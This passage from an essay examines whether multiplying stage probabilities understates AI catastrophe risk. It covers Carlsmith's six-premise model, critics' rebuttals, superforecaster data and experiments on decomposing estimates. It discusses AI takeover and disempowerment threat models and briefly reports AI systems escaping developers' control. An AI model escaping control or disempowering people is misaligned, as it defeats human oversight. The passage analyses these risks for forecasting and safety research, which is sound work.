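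The match is only weak evidence that the number of stages determined Carlsmith's answers. If it had, the six-premise version should have come out near 1.6 percent and the three-premise version near 12.5 percent, but both came out near 5 percent. Their agreement doesn't rule out an effect, though, because he adjusted them to agree.

It is more useful to work out what a pull toward one half would have done to his particular figures. Suppose Carlsmith halved the log-odds of every premise, which was the distortion in the earlier examples of likely and unlikely stages. Squaring the odds reverses it:

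| Premise | Carlsmith's figure | Figure with the pull removed |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | 65% | 78% |
| Incentives | 80% | 94% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 31% |
| Damage | 65% | 78% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 31% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 99.7% |
| **Product** | **5.1%** | **5.3%** |

The total hardly changes, because the correction lowers the probabilities of two premises and raises those of four. In the three-premise version, removing the same pull toward middling probabilities would lower the total from 4.6 to 1.0 percent. That pull therefore cannot by itself explain why Carlsmith's estimate would be too low. To explain that, critics need one of the other two errors Yudkowsky describes, failing to update on earlier stages or leaving out routes to catastrophe.

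### How closely the premises are connected

Soares also argued that the probabilities of later stages should become extreme, given that the earlier ones happen. He reasoned that the future usually surprises people, so if it follows the first couple of stages that someone named in advance, the thinking behind those stages is probably right about the rest too.

Carlsmith agreed with this but thought it depended on the argument. In his view, every argument is conjunctive to some true degree, and a good list of premises should reflect exactly that degree. He gave the example of a forecast that someone will win the lottery and then, on New Year's Day, be struck by lightning while a shark eats them. Anyone judging that forecast should split it into parts and multiply their probabilities. At the other extreme, if Trump won the nomination because he was an unusually effective campaigner, the model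 should have estimated the chance of that directly instead of using six stages that all depended on it.

He suggested that his own premises might be connected if AI improves very suddenly, if governments and companies are generally incompetent, or if Yudkowsky is right about most things. But he saw no reason why the technical difficulty of alignment should depend on when powerful AI arrives or how well society responds to it. His reply also included a two-step alternative, in which one estimates how likely general AI is to arrive by 2070 and then how likely the pessimists at MIRI are to be right.

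Putting a common cause into the model in this way can change the answer a great deal. Suppose someone gives the pessimists a 20 percent chance of being right, and thinks that catastrophe has a 90 percent probability if they are and 5 percent if they are not. The total, once the AI has arrived, is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05, or 22 percent. Most of it comes from the pessimists' view, even though this person thinks they are probably wrong. (The figures are invented.)

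Carlsmith was sympathetic to Soares's argument about one connection between the premises. Soares doubted that an AI system able to cause a trillion dollars of damage would often cause that much without killing everyone, because the range of ability between the two seemed narrow. Carlsmith was already thinking of raising his probability for the disempowerment premise. Doubling it to 80 percent would double his overall estimate to 10.3 percent.

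### Routes outside the model

Larsen, another critic of the report, questioned whether two of the premises were necessary. Somebody might build dangerous AI for personal reasons even if society offered no strong incentive. Alignment might need only a little extra computing power, yet companies that paid for it could still lose out to competitors that didn't. People could also use well-aligned AI to set up a dictatorship or lock in present-day values forever. The failure of one of Carlsmith's premises therefore does not guarantee a good outcome.

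Part of this dispute is about scope. Carlsmith explicitly left out harm from people who misuse AI, so a dictatorship that relies on obedient AI falls outside his model. The omission matters only if someone quotes his 5 percent as the risk from AI of every kind. The competition and curiosity examples do count against his estimate, because they can end in the event whose probability he was estimating.

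He didn't think there were many such routes. Nearly every scenario of AI taking over involves a trillion dollars of damage and a permanent loss of human power, so those premises exclude almost nothing. The remaining cases were those where the incentives were weak, or where alignment was easy and people failed anyway, and he doubted that these made up close to half the risk. If they made up half, the true figure would be twice the product, or about 10 percent. Soares thought the premises could miss more of the risk, mainly from accidental releases and from strange events that broke one of the conditions in unforeseen ways.

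A 2023 analysis on the forum LessWrong compared these two justifications for calling multi-stage estimates too low. Its author, who was 75 percent confident in its claims, largely agreed with Carlsmith about missing routes. A catastrophe usually implies that most of the premises were true, so the 32 possible combinations of five true-or-false premises are a less serious problem than their number suggests.

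The author thought the real problem was that the stages are connected. People rely on the same few assumptions at every stage, such as a general belief that many things change in sudden jumps. When they imagine being wrong about one stage, they still apply the same assumption to the next. People also tend to calculate such probabilities because somebody else disagrees with them, and each stage that comes true is evidence for the other person's view. A trader who loses money on Microsoft on Monday, Walmart on Tuesday and Pfizer on Wednesday should hesitate to bet against the market on Thursday, even if the reasons for each trade were unrelated.

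To illustrate the point, the author compared reviewers' probabilities for the six premises in Carlsmith's report. Of the 15 pairs of premises, 13 had a positive correlation, meaning that reviewers who gave a higher probability to one tended to give a higher probability to the other. The author told readers to put almost no trust in this result. The correlations also measure differences between people, so they could arise even if every reviewer had updated perfectly from each premise to the next.

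The analysis reports no good evidence that multiplied estimates have turned out too low. One reader argued that a six-stage estimate must nearly always be too low. The reader suggested that the chance of not underestimating a stage might be 90 percent for the first, then 80, 70, 60, 55 and 50 percent for the next five, which multiply to 8 percent. But a product can be accurate when one factor is too low and another too high. The reader also relied on the method in dispute, multiplying six guessed probabilities.

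### Writing survival as a list

Soares objected that the positive versions of Carlsmith's argument still favor survival, as the original did. When catastrophe requires every premise to be true, humanity survives if any one of them is false. Someone who is reasonably uncertain about each premise, and gives it a 50% chance of being false, would put the probability of survival at 63 in 64 with six premises and 7 in 8 with three.

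Soares proposed also writing survival as a conjunction. Humanity might need at least twenty years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem, and a research culture that takes the problem seriously and is competent to handle it. Someone trying to be modest could give these conditions probabilities of 50, 75 and 60 percent, which multiply to a 22.5 percent chance of survival. He stressed that these were not his own numbers.

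The two lists show a weakness in the method. Suppose catastrophe requires six conditions, each with a 50 percent chance, and survival requires six others with the same chances. Multiplying gives each outcome a probability of about 1.6 percent, which leaves 97 percent unaccounted for. Since humanity must either suffer the catastrophe or avoid it, at least one list must contain conditions that aren't necessary or probabilities that are far too low.

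Carlsmith found the proposal helpful but pointed out that people might survive without all three conditions. For example, a research community that was not very competent could still solve an easy problem. If humanity has a 30 percent chance of surviving when at least one condition is missing, the total chance of survival becomes 0.225 + 0.775 × 0.30, or 46 percent. The cases with a missing condition contribute more to that total than the cases where all three hold, so the answer depends heavily on a number that the list leaves out.

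The forecaster Eli Lifland made a similar criticism in a review of the report. Lifland compared the problem to a strategy board game, in which good players look for positions they are likely to win from. In Lifland's view, an analyst should ask which states of the world would make an AI catastrophe extremely unlikely, and then how humanity could reach such a state. One example might combine an agreement among the main developers to slow down, safe AI systems that police dangerous ones, and a great deal of alignment research.

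His reason was that Carlsmith's wording leads readers to think about one AI system or group of systems, when safety requires every developer to avoid disaster. The damage premise refers to "some" systems, so any of them could make it true, which is easy to miss. If each of twenty developers independently had a 5 percent chance of releasing a system that caused such damage, the chance of at least one doing so would be 64 percent. A reader who imagined a typical developer might give an answer much closer to 5 percent.

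Carlsmith accepted that humanity needs a state in which nobody deploys such a system, and said the report could have made this clearer. But he thought estimating the chance of a good future was too broad a task, because it would bring in misuse, mediocre outcomes and risks unrelated to AI. Lifland replied that one could leave those out of the model and still ask which states would be stable enough to prevent the catastrophe.

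### When the list makes doom look certain

A list of requirements for survival can mislead in the same way as a list of requirements for catastrophe. In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, Soares (2022) put the chance that misaligned AI causes ruin within the lifetimes of people now alive at more than 90 percent, and named about fifteen things that would have to go right to prevent it. For example, a leading organisation would have to know of a workable plan and have time to carry it out. Researchers would have to notice every lethal problem early enough to solve it. The organisation would also have to tell real solutions from fake ones, avoid splitting up, and keep its technology from leaking.

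If someone gave each of fifteen requirements an even chance and multiplied them, humanity's chance of survival would be about 1 in 33,000. Soares anticipated this objection and accepted that the requirements were connected, since a society able to meet one of them is probably better at meeting the others. The chance of survival could not fall below the chance that he was wrong about humanity's competence, however many problems he listed.

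For example, if there is a 10 percent chance that humanity is highly competent and would meet each requirement with 99 percent probability, the chance of survival is at least 0.10 × 0.99¹⁵, or 8.6 percent. Soares was pessimistic because he had a low opinion of that competence, and he cited the US government's response to COVID-19 as evidence. He also said the list was only a rough picture of his views. The length of the list therefore adds little to his case. A reader who thinks better of governments and AI companies can accept all fifteen requirements and still expect humanity to survive.

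The same problem comes up in an online dialogue between two invented characters, Doomimir and the less pessimistic Simplicia. Doomimir argues that researchers can correct an AI system's mistakes while it is weaker than humans, but not once it is stronger. He adds that if two dozen things change between those periods, researchers will not get all of them right on the first try. Simplicia asks whether this is the multiple-stage fallacy in reverse.

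She supposes that the correct probability of success is 90 percent. Somebody who splits success into 24 steps, treats them as independent and gives each a 95 percent chance will get 0.95²⁴, or 29 percent. Each step would need a 99.6 percent chance to give 90 percent overall, and few people would dare to put a figure that high. She compares this with AI systems that generate pictures. A sceptic could have listed hands, birds, composition and colour as separate things that might go wrong, but one training method dealt with all of them.

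Doomimir calls this a stupid question and never answers it. A reader of the dialogue gave a better reply, accepting Simplicia's arithmetic but disputing her example. The reader pointed out that early picture generators were terrible and that developers improved them over many attempts. A bad picture does no harm, so the developers never had to get everything right the first time.

Another reader noted that, in such arguments generally, the direction of the connection also depends on how earlier problems were handled. A team that keeps discovering problems only after they occur is less likely to prevent the next one, while a team's record of preventing every small problem so far is some reason to expect that it will prevent a large one.

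A story of catastrophe that isn't split into stages can have hidden conditions of its own. A reader of Soares's list complained that it assumed, without saying so, that an early rogue AI would succeed in defeating humanity. The reader also objected to equating alignment failure with existential risk, since an AI system could do things that people don't want without driving them extinct. Carlsmith makes the step from serious damage to disempowerment a separate premise and gives it a probability of 40 percent. Someone who judges Soares's list as a whole may never notice this step.

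### Bentham's Bulldog's five stages

The dispute resumed after Yudkowsky and Soares published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. A philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog reviewed it and estimated the risk by listing five things that might prevent disaster. Each probability assumes that the earlier ones have failed to do so:

| What might prevent disaster | Probability that it does | Probability that disaster is still possible |
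|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent AI agents | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training makes them safe enough | 70% | 27% |
| Researchers find better alignment methods | 70% | 8.1% |
| A frightening near miss leads people to shut the AI down | 60% | 3.2% |
| The AI is unable to kill or disempower everyone | 20% | 2.6% |

He called a 2.6 percent risk of this kind insane and wanted the world to do far more about it. The figure covers only misaligned AI, and he put the chance of people using AI to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways at about 8 percent.

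He also answered the charge of committing the multiple-stage fallacy before anyone made it. He argued that his probabilities were explicitly conditional, and that people make the opposite mistake when they forget to multiply at all. He saw no link between the stages of his own argument like the one in Trump's campaign, where early victories made later ones likely. Even if ordinary training failed to make AI safe, he thought, researchers might well find something better.

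Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, replied that the estimate contained all three of Yudkowsky's errors. Harms accepted that reasoning in stages is sometimes useful and that the blogger had avoided its most obvious mistakes. But calling a probability conditional does not guarantee that the person estimating it has imagined the condition properly.

The review had recommended taking an outside view of each step, which means relying on general experience instead of the details of the case. Harms showed that this could produce a high probability of doom. To survive superintelligent AI for a century, humanity must survive each year in turn. Someone who knows nothing in particular about 2093 might think a 99 percent chance of surviving that year is reasonable. Using that figure for all 100 years gives a 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent, chance of surviving the century, and so a 63 percent chance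 of doom.

Dividing survival into yearly probabilities pushes the estimate of doom up. A 95 percent chance of surviving the century requires about 99.95 percent a year, and almost nobody can intuitively distinguish that from 99 percent. Also, a civilisation that had lived alongside superintelligent AI until 2093 would probably have found a lasting solution, so its chance of surviving one more year should be far above 99 percent.

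### Merged stages and counting twice

In his most testable criticism, Harms asked why the two alignment stages were separate, since both were about whether some method would make AI safe. If the first stage has a 70 percent chance of making AI safe, and the second has a 70 percent chance when the first fails, the combined chance is 1 − 0.30 × 0.30, or 91 percent.

Anyone could check this by first asking the merged question, how likely it is that some alignment method will work. If Bentham's Bulldog would answer 91 percent, dividing the question did not change his estimate. If he would answer 70 percent, as he did for each half, his final estimate would rise from 2.6 to 8.6 percent. Nobody has published an answer he gave to the merged question before dividing it.

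The evidence for the two stages also overlaps. One reason for optimism about better methods was that developers can shape an AI system's motives through reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good behaviour. But the ordinary training in the previous stage already uses reinforcement learning, and the second stage applies only if that training has failed. Harms thought the review also counted several other reasons twice, such as training AI in many different environments. If he is right, 70 percent is too high for the second attempt, even if each reason looks sensible by itself.

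A global ban also appears in two places, because it could stop superintelligence from being built or follow a near miss. Harms suggested a simpler model with two stages: humanity might not build superintelligence, and if it does, things might still be fine for any of several reasons. The review's own figures imply a 97 percent chance that things would be fine if superintelligence were built. This claim is much more striking than separate estimates of 70 percent for each of two stages, 60 percent for another and 20 percent for the last, and readers can more easily judge whether to believe it.

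Harms then made a list himself, of five things that must all happen for a near miss to save humanity: the AI does something frightening, people notice, they unite to stop it, they win, and they ban the technology more or less permanently. Using the review's example of 80 percent per step, he got a probability of about one in three and called the original 60 percent insanely overconfident. Replacing the 60 percent with one in three raises the model's total only to 4.4 percent.

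Harms's five steps are open to the same objection he had just made to someone else's. People who notice a frightening AI are more likely to unite against it, and a coalition strong enough to defeat it may be strong enough to enforce a ban. A near miss could also help in other ways, such as by causing a delay that gave researchers time to finish their work. None of this shows that 60 percent was right, but the figure Harms got by multiplying his steps is no more reliable than the one he was criticising.

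He also named several routes to disaster that the five stages omit. One hostile system might be able to hold humanity hostage even if nearly all the others were well behaved. People might hand over power gradually because those who refused could not compete. As with Carlsmith, part of this objection is about scope. The review estimated misuse separately, so a reader who wants the total risk must combine that estimate with the 2.6 percent.

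### Same premises, different answers

If the form of a model determined the result, people who used the same form would get similar answers. They don't. Lifland disliked Carlsmith's premises but gave his own probabilities for them anyway:

| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Lifland | Lifland's figure divided by Carlsmith's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | 65% | 65% | 1.0 |
| Incentives | 80% | 90% | 1.1 |
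| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 75% | 1.9 |
| Damage | 65% | 90% | 1.4 |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 80% | 2.0 |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 1.0 |
| **Product** | **5%** | **30%** | **5.8** |

Two premises account for most of the difference. Lifland thought that alignment was more likely to be hard, and that a world that had already suffered a trillion dollars of damage was more likely to lose control completely. His estimate rose only to 35 or 40 percent when he included AI catastrophes that do not fit the six premises, so adding them changed his estimate much less than the probabilities he gave the premises.

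Soares got about 77 percent from Carlsmith's three-premise version and said that such a large gap had to reflect real disagreement about AI. Robins used a longer list of eleven claims, each of which would count against doom if true, and gave probabilities for ten of them. Multiplying nine 50 percent chances would give 0.2 percent, but Robins got 42 percent because he gave several of the claims only a 1 percent chance of being true. He later lowered his estimate for reasons unrelated to the number of claims.

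These comparisons rule out the strongest version of the criticism, that enough stages will always produce a low number. A low number also requires someone to believe, or at least write down, that several of the stages are doubtful. Structure may still affect the estimates, however. Lifland and Soares both knew about the multiple-stage fallacy and may have raised their answers to avoid it, and Carlsmith might have given a higher figure if he had never seen the list.

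The structural errors in Carlsmith's estimate can be roughly bounded. If his premises missed half of the relevant catastrophes, his estimate would double. If he also underrated the link between damage and disempowerment by as much as Lifland's figure suggests, it would double again, to about 20 percent. That would be a serious error for anyone deciding how much to spend on AI safety, but his corrected estimate would still be far from Soares's.

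The rest of the gap concerns AI and the institutions that control it. Bentham's Bulldog regards current AI models as friendly and expects more of the same training to keep them friendly. Harms thinks that no existing model is aligned, and that current models seem harmless mainly because they are too weak to do much damage. The two could still disagree about this even if they agreed on every probability rule and on the wording of every stage.

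They also disagree about how governments would respond to a near miss. Bentham's Bulldog expects a ban if AI does something terrible enough, and cites the retreat from nuclear power after Chernobyl. Harms points out that many nuclear plants kept running and countries are building new ones. He thinks governments would be more likely to close civilian projects and race each other to build superintelligence themselves. Robins sees some evidence for the more hopeful view. He raised his probability that humans would stop a misaligned AI in time from 20 to 30 percent after a year in which several AI systems escaped their developers' control without causing a catastrophe, and companies and officials began to react.

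## Direct estimates compared with multiplied ones

A good test of whether Carlsmith's six premises lowered people's answers would have the same people judge the same catastrophe twice, once as a whole and once stage by stage. The closest to this is a review of his report by superforecasters, who gave a probability for each premise and another for the catastrophe. It is a poor test because most of them seem to have calculated the overall probability by multiplying the other six. Experiments with known answers allow a cleaner comparison, but in most of them people estimate quantities, such as the number of car accidents in a year, rather than the probability of an event.

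### The superforecasters' medians

Open Philanthropy paid the forecasting company Good Judgment for the review. In September 2022, 21 superforecasters, ten of them classed as AI experts, each worked through the premises alone. They then discussed their answers on a shared platform, where other superforecasters added forecasts, and everyone could update a last time in May 2023. These were the median answers, with each premise judged on the assumption that the earlier ones are true:

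| Premise | Working alone, 2022 | After discussion, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | 67.5% | 80% |
| Incentives | 85% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 50% | 58% |
| Damage | 30% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 13.5% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 76.5% | 40% |
| **Product of these medians** | **0.9%** | **0.2%** |
| **Median overall estimate** | **0.3%** | **1%** |

The final group was more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three premises and much more optimistic about the other three. Part of the gap is about ethics rather than forecasting, because Carlsmith regards the last premise, that a permanent loss of human power would be an existential catastrophe, as largely an ethical question. If his 95 percent for that premise replaced the group's 40 percent, the group's final medians would multiply to 0.5 percent.

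In the 2022 column, the product is about three times the group's overall estimate. By 2023 the product had fallen and the overall estimate had risen to five times the product, which is consistent with the critics' view. Both gaps are weak evidence about the effect of multiplication, because the median answers to different questions can come from different people.

Suppose one forecaster gives two stages probabilities of 90 and 10 percent, and another gives them 10 and 90 percent, so each forecaster's product is 9 percent. If a third forecaster gives both stages 90 percent, the median for each stage is 90 percent, and the medians multiply to 81 percent. If the third forecaster gives both stages 10 percent instead, the medians multiply to 1 percent. The median of the three forecasters' own products is 9 percent in both cases, so multiplying the medians gives a result nine times too high in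 the first case and nine times too low in the second, even though each forecaster multiplied correctly.

The same thing happened in the first round. Twenty of the 21 superforecasters answered all six questions, and the median of their individual products is 0.14 percent, about a sixth of the 0.9 percent obtained by multiplying the six medians. The mean of the products is 1.5 percent, about four fifths of which comes from two people whose products were 16 and 8 percent. Anyone arguing that six stages made the superforecasters' answer too low first has to choose which of these three figures to treat as their answer.

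Good Judgment's public spreadsheet has individual answers only for the first round, so we can't tell from it what caused the final gap between 0.2 and 1 percent. The gap could come entirely from combining medians, or some forecasters could have given overall probabilities higher than the product of their own estimates for each step.

### Unlikely stages

The median superforecaster's doubts were concentrated in a few stages, which bears on whether answers were pulled toward one half. If everyone had given each premise an even chance, as Soares feared, the product would have been 1.6 percent, but 17 of the 20 products are lower. Some forecasters also gave extreme answers. One gave the damage premise a probability of 0.001 percent, and several gave a premise 100 percent.

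Suppose the final medians nevertheless came from people who had halved the log-odds of every premise. Doubling the log-odds to correct for this lowers the probability of disempowerment from 5 to 0.3 percent and of damage from 25 to 10 percent, and the product falls from 0.2 to 0.005 percent. The halving would have made the superforecasters' product about forty times too high but left Carlsmith's almost unchanged. As with Carlsmith's estimate, a critic who thinks 0.2 percent is too low would have to blame one of Yudkowsky's other two errors.

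Other superforecasters have given low probabilities without going through the premises. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, 88 of them estimated the probability that AI causes human extinction, defined as a population below 5,000. Their median was 0.03 percent by 2050 and 0.38 percent by 2100. These are not direct estimates of Carlsmith's outcome, which is broader because it includes a future where people survive without power. They still make it less likely that the six stages alone explain why superforecasters give estimates so far below Carlsmith's.

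### The 6 percent estimate

Good Judgment's forecasters also gave an answer closer to a direct estimate. Assuming that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists by 2070, they estimated the probability that, by 2200, loss of control over it leads to extinction or drastically curtails humanity's potential. Their final median was 6 percent. The difference between this and 1 percent looks like strong evidence that listing the stages lowered the answer.

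But the two numbers describe different events. The 1 percent covers catastrophes by 2070, and the 6 percent covers catastrophes by 2200. The 1 percent also accounts for the chance that the AI systems never arrive, while the question about AGI assumes that AGI does. The group evidently thought AGI was harder to achieve than the systems in Carlsmith's first premise, since it gave AGI a 40 percent probability by 2070 and those systems 80 percent. The question about AGI also does not require strong incentives or a trillion dollars of damage, so it includes routes to catastrophe that the premises exclude.

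Multiplying 40 percent by 6 percent gives a 2.4 percent chance that AGI arrives by 2070 and causes a catastrophe by 2200. This is only a rough guide, because it is another product of medians. Someone could consistently believe that and also put the chance of catastrophe by 2070 at 1 percent, if more than half of the danger comes after 2070 or by other routes.

### Each forecaster's own product

Good Judgment ended its survey by describing the multi-stage fallacy and asking forecasters whether the product of their six answers differed significantly from the probability they would have given directly, and in which direction. The spreadsheet has no column for the replies, but it does include each forecaster's overall estimate, which anyone can compare with that product.

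For 13 of the 21 people, the overall estimate matches the product of their answers, apart from rounding. One person's answers multiply to 0.29 percent, and their overall estimate is 0.3 percent. Another's multiply to 0.8 percent, the same as their overall estimate. These people almost certainly multiplied, because separate judgments would be very unlikely to agree this closely on numbers as small as 0.000002 percent. Their overall estimates therefore can't show whether multiplying changed their minds.

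Three more cases are unclear. One forecaster skipped a premise, one gave the total only as "less than 1%", and one gave two totals, 20 percent and about zero. That leaves five:

| Forecaster | Product of six answers | Overall estimate | Estimate divided by product |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI expert 4 | 0.007% | 5% | 700 |
| AI expert 9 | 0.4% | 15% | 37 |
| AI expert 10 | 0.005% | 0.1% | 21 |
| Non-expert 1 | 2.8% | 5% | 1.8 |
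| Non-expert 6 | 16% | 12% | 0.75 |

Four of the five experts gave a higher overall probability than the product of their stage estimates, as the critics would expect. But the two largest gaps, for experts 4 and 9, may have arisen because they gave unconditional probabilities for stages that were meant to be conditional. Their overall estimates, 5 and 15 percent respectively, are the same as their answers for disempowerment. Expert 4 gave the last three premises 7, 5 and 6 percent, which look much more like unconditional estimates of roughly the same disaster than like the chance of disempowerment in a world where AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage.

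If these two forecasters did give unconditional answers, multiplying those answers counts the same doubts several times, and their overall estimates are the better guide to what they believed. The multi-stage method would then have failed, though clearer instructions might prevent this. The forecasters may also have understood the questions, judged the whole separately, and reached the same number by coincidence.

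Expert 10's gap is partly a result of averaging. This person answered everything twice, once for each of two definitions of a term, and the spreadsheet shows the averages. Multiplying averages can give a smaller number than averaging the two products, but with these figures that effect could account for an overall estimate of at most 0.03 percent, and the expert gave 0.1 percent. The two non-experts' direct estimates differ from their products by less than a factor of two, one higher and one lower.

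### Critics who tried both

A dozen other people had reviewed Carlsmith's report earlier. Nine of them gave all six probabilities, and for eight of those nine the overall figure is close to the product, even though, according to the table of their answers, the overall figures do not necessarily come from the premises.

The exception is Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who worried about the multi-stage fallacy and argued for giving the most pessimistic people some weight. His six answers multiply to 44 percent, but he put the overall probability at 65 percent. He gave feasibility 77 percent, so to reach 65 percent he would have needed to put each of the other five premises at about 97 percent. His answers for those five ranged from 75 to 98 percent. This is a clear case of a direct estimate that is higher than the product, but he knew of the argument that it should be higher, and his estimate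 may include routes that the premises don't cover.

In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares ran a small test on himself. He first gave the premises in the three-premise version probabilities of 85, 95 and 95 percent, which multiply to 77 percent. He then guessed that the six-premise version would come out lower, and filled it in off the cuff, to the nearest five points, with 85, 100, 90, 95, 95 and 100 percent. The product was 69 percent.

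Splitting the premises lowered Soares's total probability. He gave alignment difficulty 95 percent in the short version, but incentives and alignment together got 90 percent in the long one. He also split his final 95 percent estimate into two stages of 95 percent and one of 100, which multiply to 90. The drop is small and depends on his rounding. Raising alignment difficulty to 95 percent and either of the two 95 percent stages to 100 would restore the total to 77. He had also predicted the result before working it out, so the test wasn't blind. Soares thought even 77 percent was too low, because some catastrophes would not fit the premises and because he expected his conditional probabilities to rise if he thought about them longer.

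Lifland's two figures, 30 percent and 35 to 40 percent, differ because the second covers more events. Together they imply that the premises cover 75 to 86 percent of the danger as Lifland sees it.

### Quantities with known answers

None of these comparisons can show which figure is more accurate, since nobody knows the true probability. Psychologists have tested accuracy by asking people to estimate quantities that could be looked up. Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, asked questions such as how many packs of Polaroid film Americans had used in 1970. Their results suggested that people may be more accurate when they estimate the parts and a computer does the arithmetic than when they do both in their heads.

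Later work made the advice more conditional. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, expected splitting to help only with very large and uncertain numbers, for which people have little intuition. They recruited 280 people through a university newspaper and randomly assigned them to estimate quantities either directly or through parts that multiply to the answer. The table shows the typical error as a factor, so that 2 means twice or half the true value:

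| Quantity (for the United States unless stated) | True value | Error of direct estimates | Error of multiplied estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin, in inches | 3.71 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Presidents so far | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Immigrants from Argentina per year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 46.8 |
| Bank failures | 4,004 | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Area in square miles | 3.5 million | 33.9 | 1.7 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.8 | 11.0 |
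| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 23.4 million | 20.0 | 15.9 |
| Car accidents per year | 24.1 million | 93.3 | 1.9 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made per year | 124 million | 17.4 | 10.0 |
| Bushels of wheat grown in the world per year | 4.2 billion | 45.7 | 6.9 |

Splitting improved the estimates for five of the six large quantities and made them worse for three of the four small ones. For the area of the country, the middle half of the direct guesses ran from 10,000 to 2 million square miles, all below the true area. The middle half of the multiplied estimates ran from about 2.5 to 5.8 million, a range that included the true area.

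MacGregor and Armstrong report a roughly twentyfold gain on the large quantities, but they get this by subtracting one error factor from the other. Dividing them, the natural way to compare factors, gives about a fourfold improvement for the median problem. Only three of the five improvements were statistically significant on their own. The error factor of 1.9 for car accidents is also hard to reconcile with the paper's figures for the spread of the answers. A quarter of the multiplied estimates were too low by a factor of twenty or more, so 1.9 seems to be the error of the group's average rather than a typical person's error.

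MacGregor and Armstrong found the same pattern when they reanalysed two earlier studies. For six large quantities that people disagreed about, splitting the estimate cut the typical error from a factor of 99 to a factor of 3. For five smaller quantities that people roughly agreed on, it raised the error from a factor of 1.8 to 2.3. In the 1975 study, the error on three large quantities fell from a factor of 18 to 5.7.

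The Argentine question shows how splitting goes wrong. One of its parts was the US population, which MacGregor and Armstrong had assumed people would know, but the median answer was off by a factor of two. Answers for each part varied as much as direct answers for the whole. Splitting therefore replaced one hard question with several, and the errors accumulated.

Errors accumulate fastest when they are in the same direction. Two parts that are each 20 percent too high give a product 44 percent too high. Six such parts give nearly three times the right answer, and six that are each 20 percent too low give about a quarter of it. *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation* identifies this sensitivity to correlated errors as a weakness of multiplying parts. A mistaken view of AI progress or of governments may well bias someone's estimates for all six of Carlsmith's premises.

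People who split the problem were only slightly more realistic about their accuracy than people who answered directly. On average, they expected 33 percent of their estimates to be within a tenth of the true value, and 9 percent were. Those who answered directly expected 39 percent to be that close, and 11 percent were.

These findings apply most easily to AI risk models that estimate quantities, such as Murray and colleagues' cyberattack models, which estimate expected annual harm. Few people have an intuitive sense of that total in dollars, but modellers can check some of its parts against records, just as one could look up the US population.

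A probability of catastrophe is different, since it cannot exceed 1 and Carlsmith's 5 percent is not hard to imagine. MacGregor and Armstrong expected people to have similar trouble with very small numbers, such as one in ten million, but to guess too high instead of too low. They gave the yearly chance of dying from botulism as an example, but all ten quantities they tested were larger than 1. If the chance of an AI catastrophe is tiny, splitting it into stages of familiar size might help for the same reason, but the experiment gives no such reason to split a probability of 5 or 50 percent.

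### Event probabilities with known answers

*Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* reports two experiments on probabilities themselves. Graduate business students answered 32 general-knowledge questions directly and with the help of a related event. If A is the statement in question and B is the related event, the calculation is:

P(A) = P(B) × P(A given B) + P(not B) × P(A given not B)

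The students gave the three judgments this needs, and the researchers combined them. They measured accuracy with a quadratic scoring rule, which penalises the squared distance between a probability and the truth. The penalty for a probability of 90 percent is 0.01 if the statement is true and 0.81 if it is false. The students also repeated the questionnaire so the researchers could check how stable their answers were. The combined estimates were more accurate and more consistent than the direct ones.

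This is encouraging for people who split up probabilities, but the students were not multiplying a chain. The formula gives a weighted average of the two conditional probabilities, so the result always lies between them. It also covers the cases where B is false, so it leaves out no route to A. Carlsmith's chain has neither property. The experiment is more relevant to his alternative suggestion, which is to judge how likely the pessimists are to be right, and how likely catastrophe is if they are right and if they are wrong.

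Averaging also explains much of the gain in consistency. *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition* derives a formula for the random error in such estimates from the properties of their parts. For example, suppose each probability an expert gives has a random, independent error of about 10 percentage points. If B has a 50 percent chance and the conditional probabilities are 60 and 40 percent, the errors partly cancel, and the combined estimate is off by about 7.5 points. If the conditional probabilities are 90 and 10 percent, the combined estimate depends heavily on the judgment of B and is off by nearly 11 points, slightly worse than a direct one.

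Adding more related events need not help either. *Choosing the number of conditioning events in judgemental forecasting* (1997) considers forecasters who estimate a quantity by judging its average in each of several cases and weighting the averages by how likely the cases are. Earlier analyses had assumed that people judge each case equally well however many there are, which is unrealistic and in some respects mathematically impossible. The paper drops that assumption and finds that splitting can be always worthwhile, never worthwhile, or worthwhile only near the best number of cases, depending on how quickly the judgments change as cases are added. These results are about a model, so they don't give modellers a specific number to aim for.

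Random errors in these calculations are less worrying than systematic ones. If an expert's errors on six stages are independent and average zero, the product will also be right on average, although any single product may be far off. Averaging the products of many such experts would remove most of the random error, but not a shared bias toward one half.

Another limit of the general-knowledge experiment is that its scoring rule barely distinguishes between small probabilities. If an event doesn't happen, an estimate of 1 percent gets a penalty of 0.0001 and an estimate of 0.1 percent gets a penalty of 0.000001. That difference is negligible over 32 questions, but for AI catastrophe, the gap between 1 percent and 0.1 percent is roughly the gap between the superforecasters' overall estimate and their median product.

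Among comparisons with known answers, the marble experiment by Nilsson and colleagues is the closest to an actual chain. The students' direct answers for pairs of marbles were too high on average. Multiplying their estimates for single boxes gives an answer that is too low for two common marbles. For two rare ones, the product is too high, but by less than the typical direct answer. If this pattern carries over to AI catastrophe, the safer method depends on who is answering. Soares puts each stage between 85 and 100 percent, like someone judging common marbles, so multiplying could easily make his answer too low. The superforecasters' figures for damage and disempowerment are closer to those for rare marbles, so multiplying would give an answer that is too high, but probably by less than a direct guess.

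## Detecting and reducing the effect of structure

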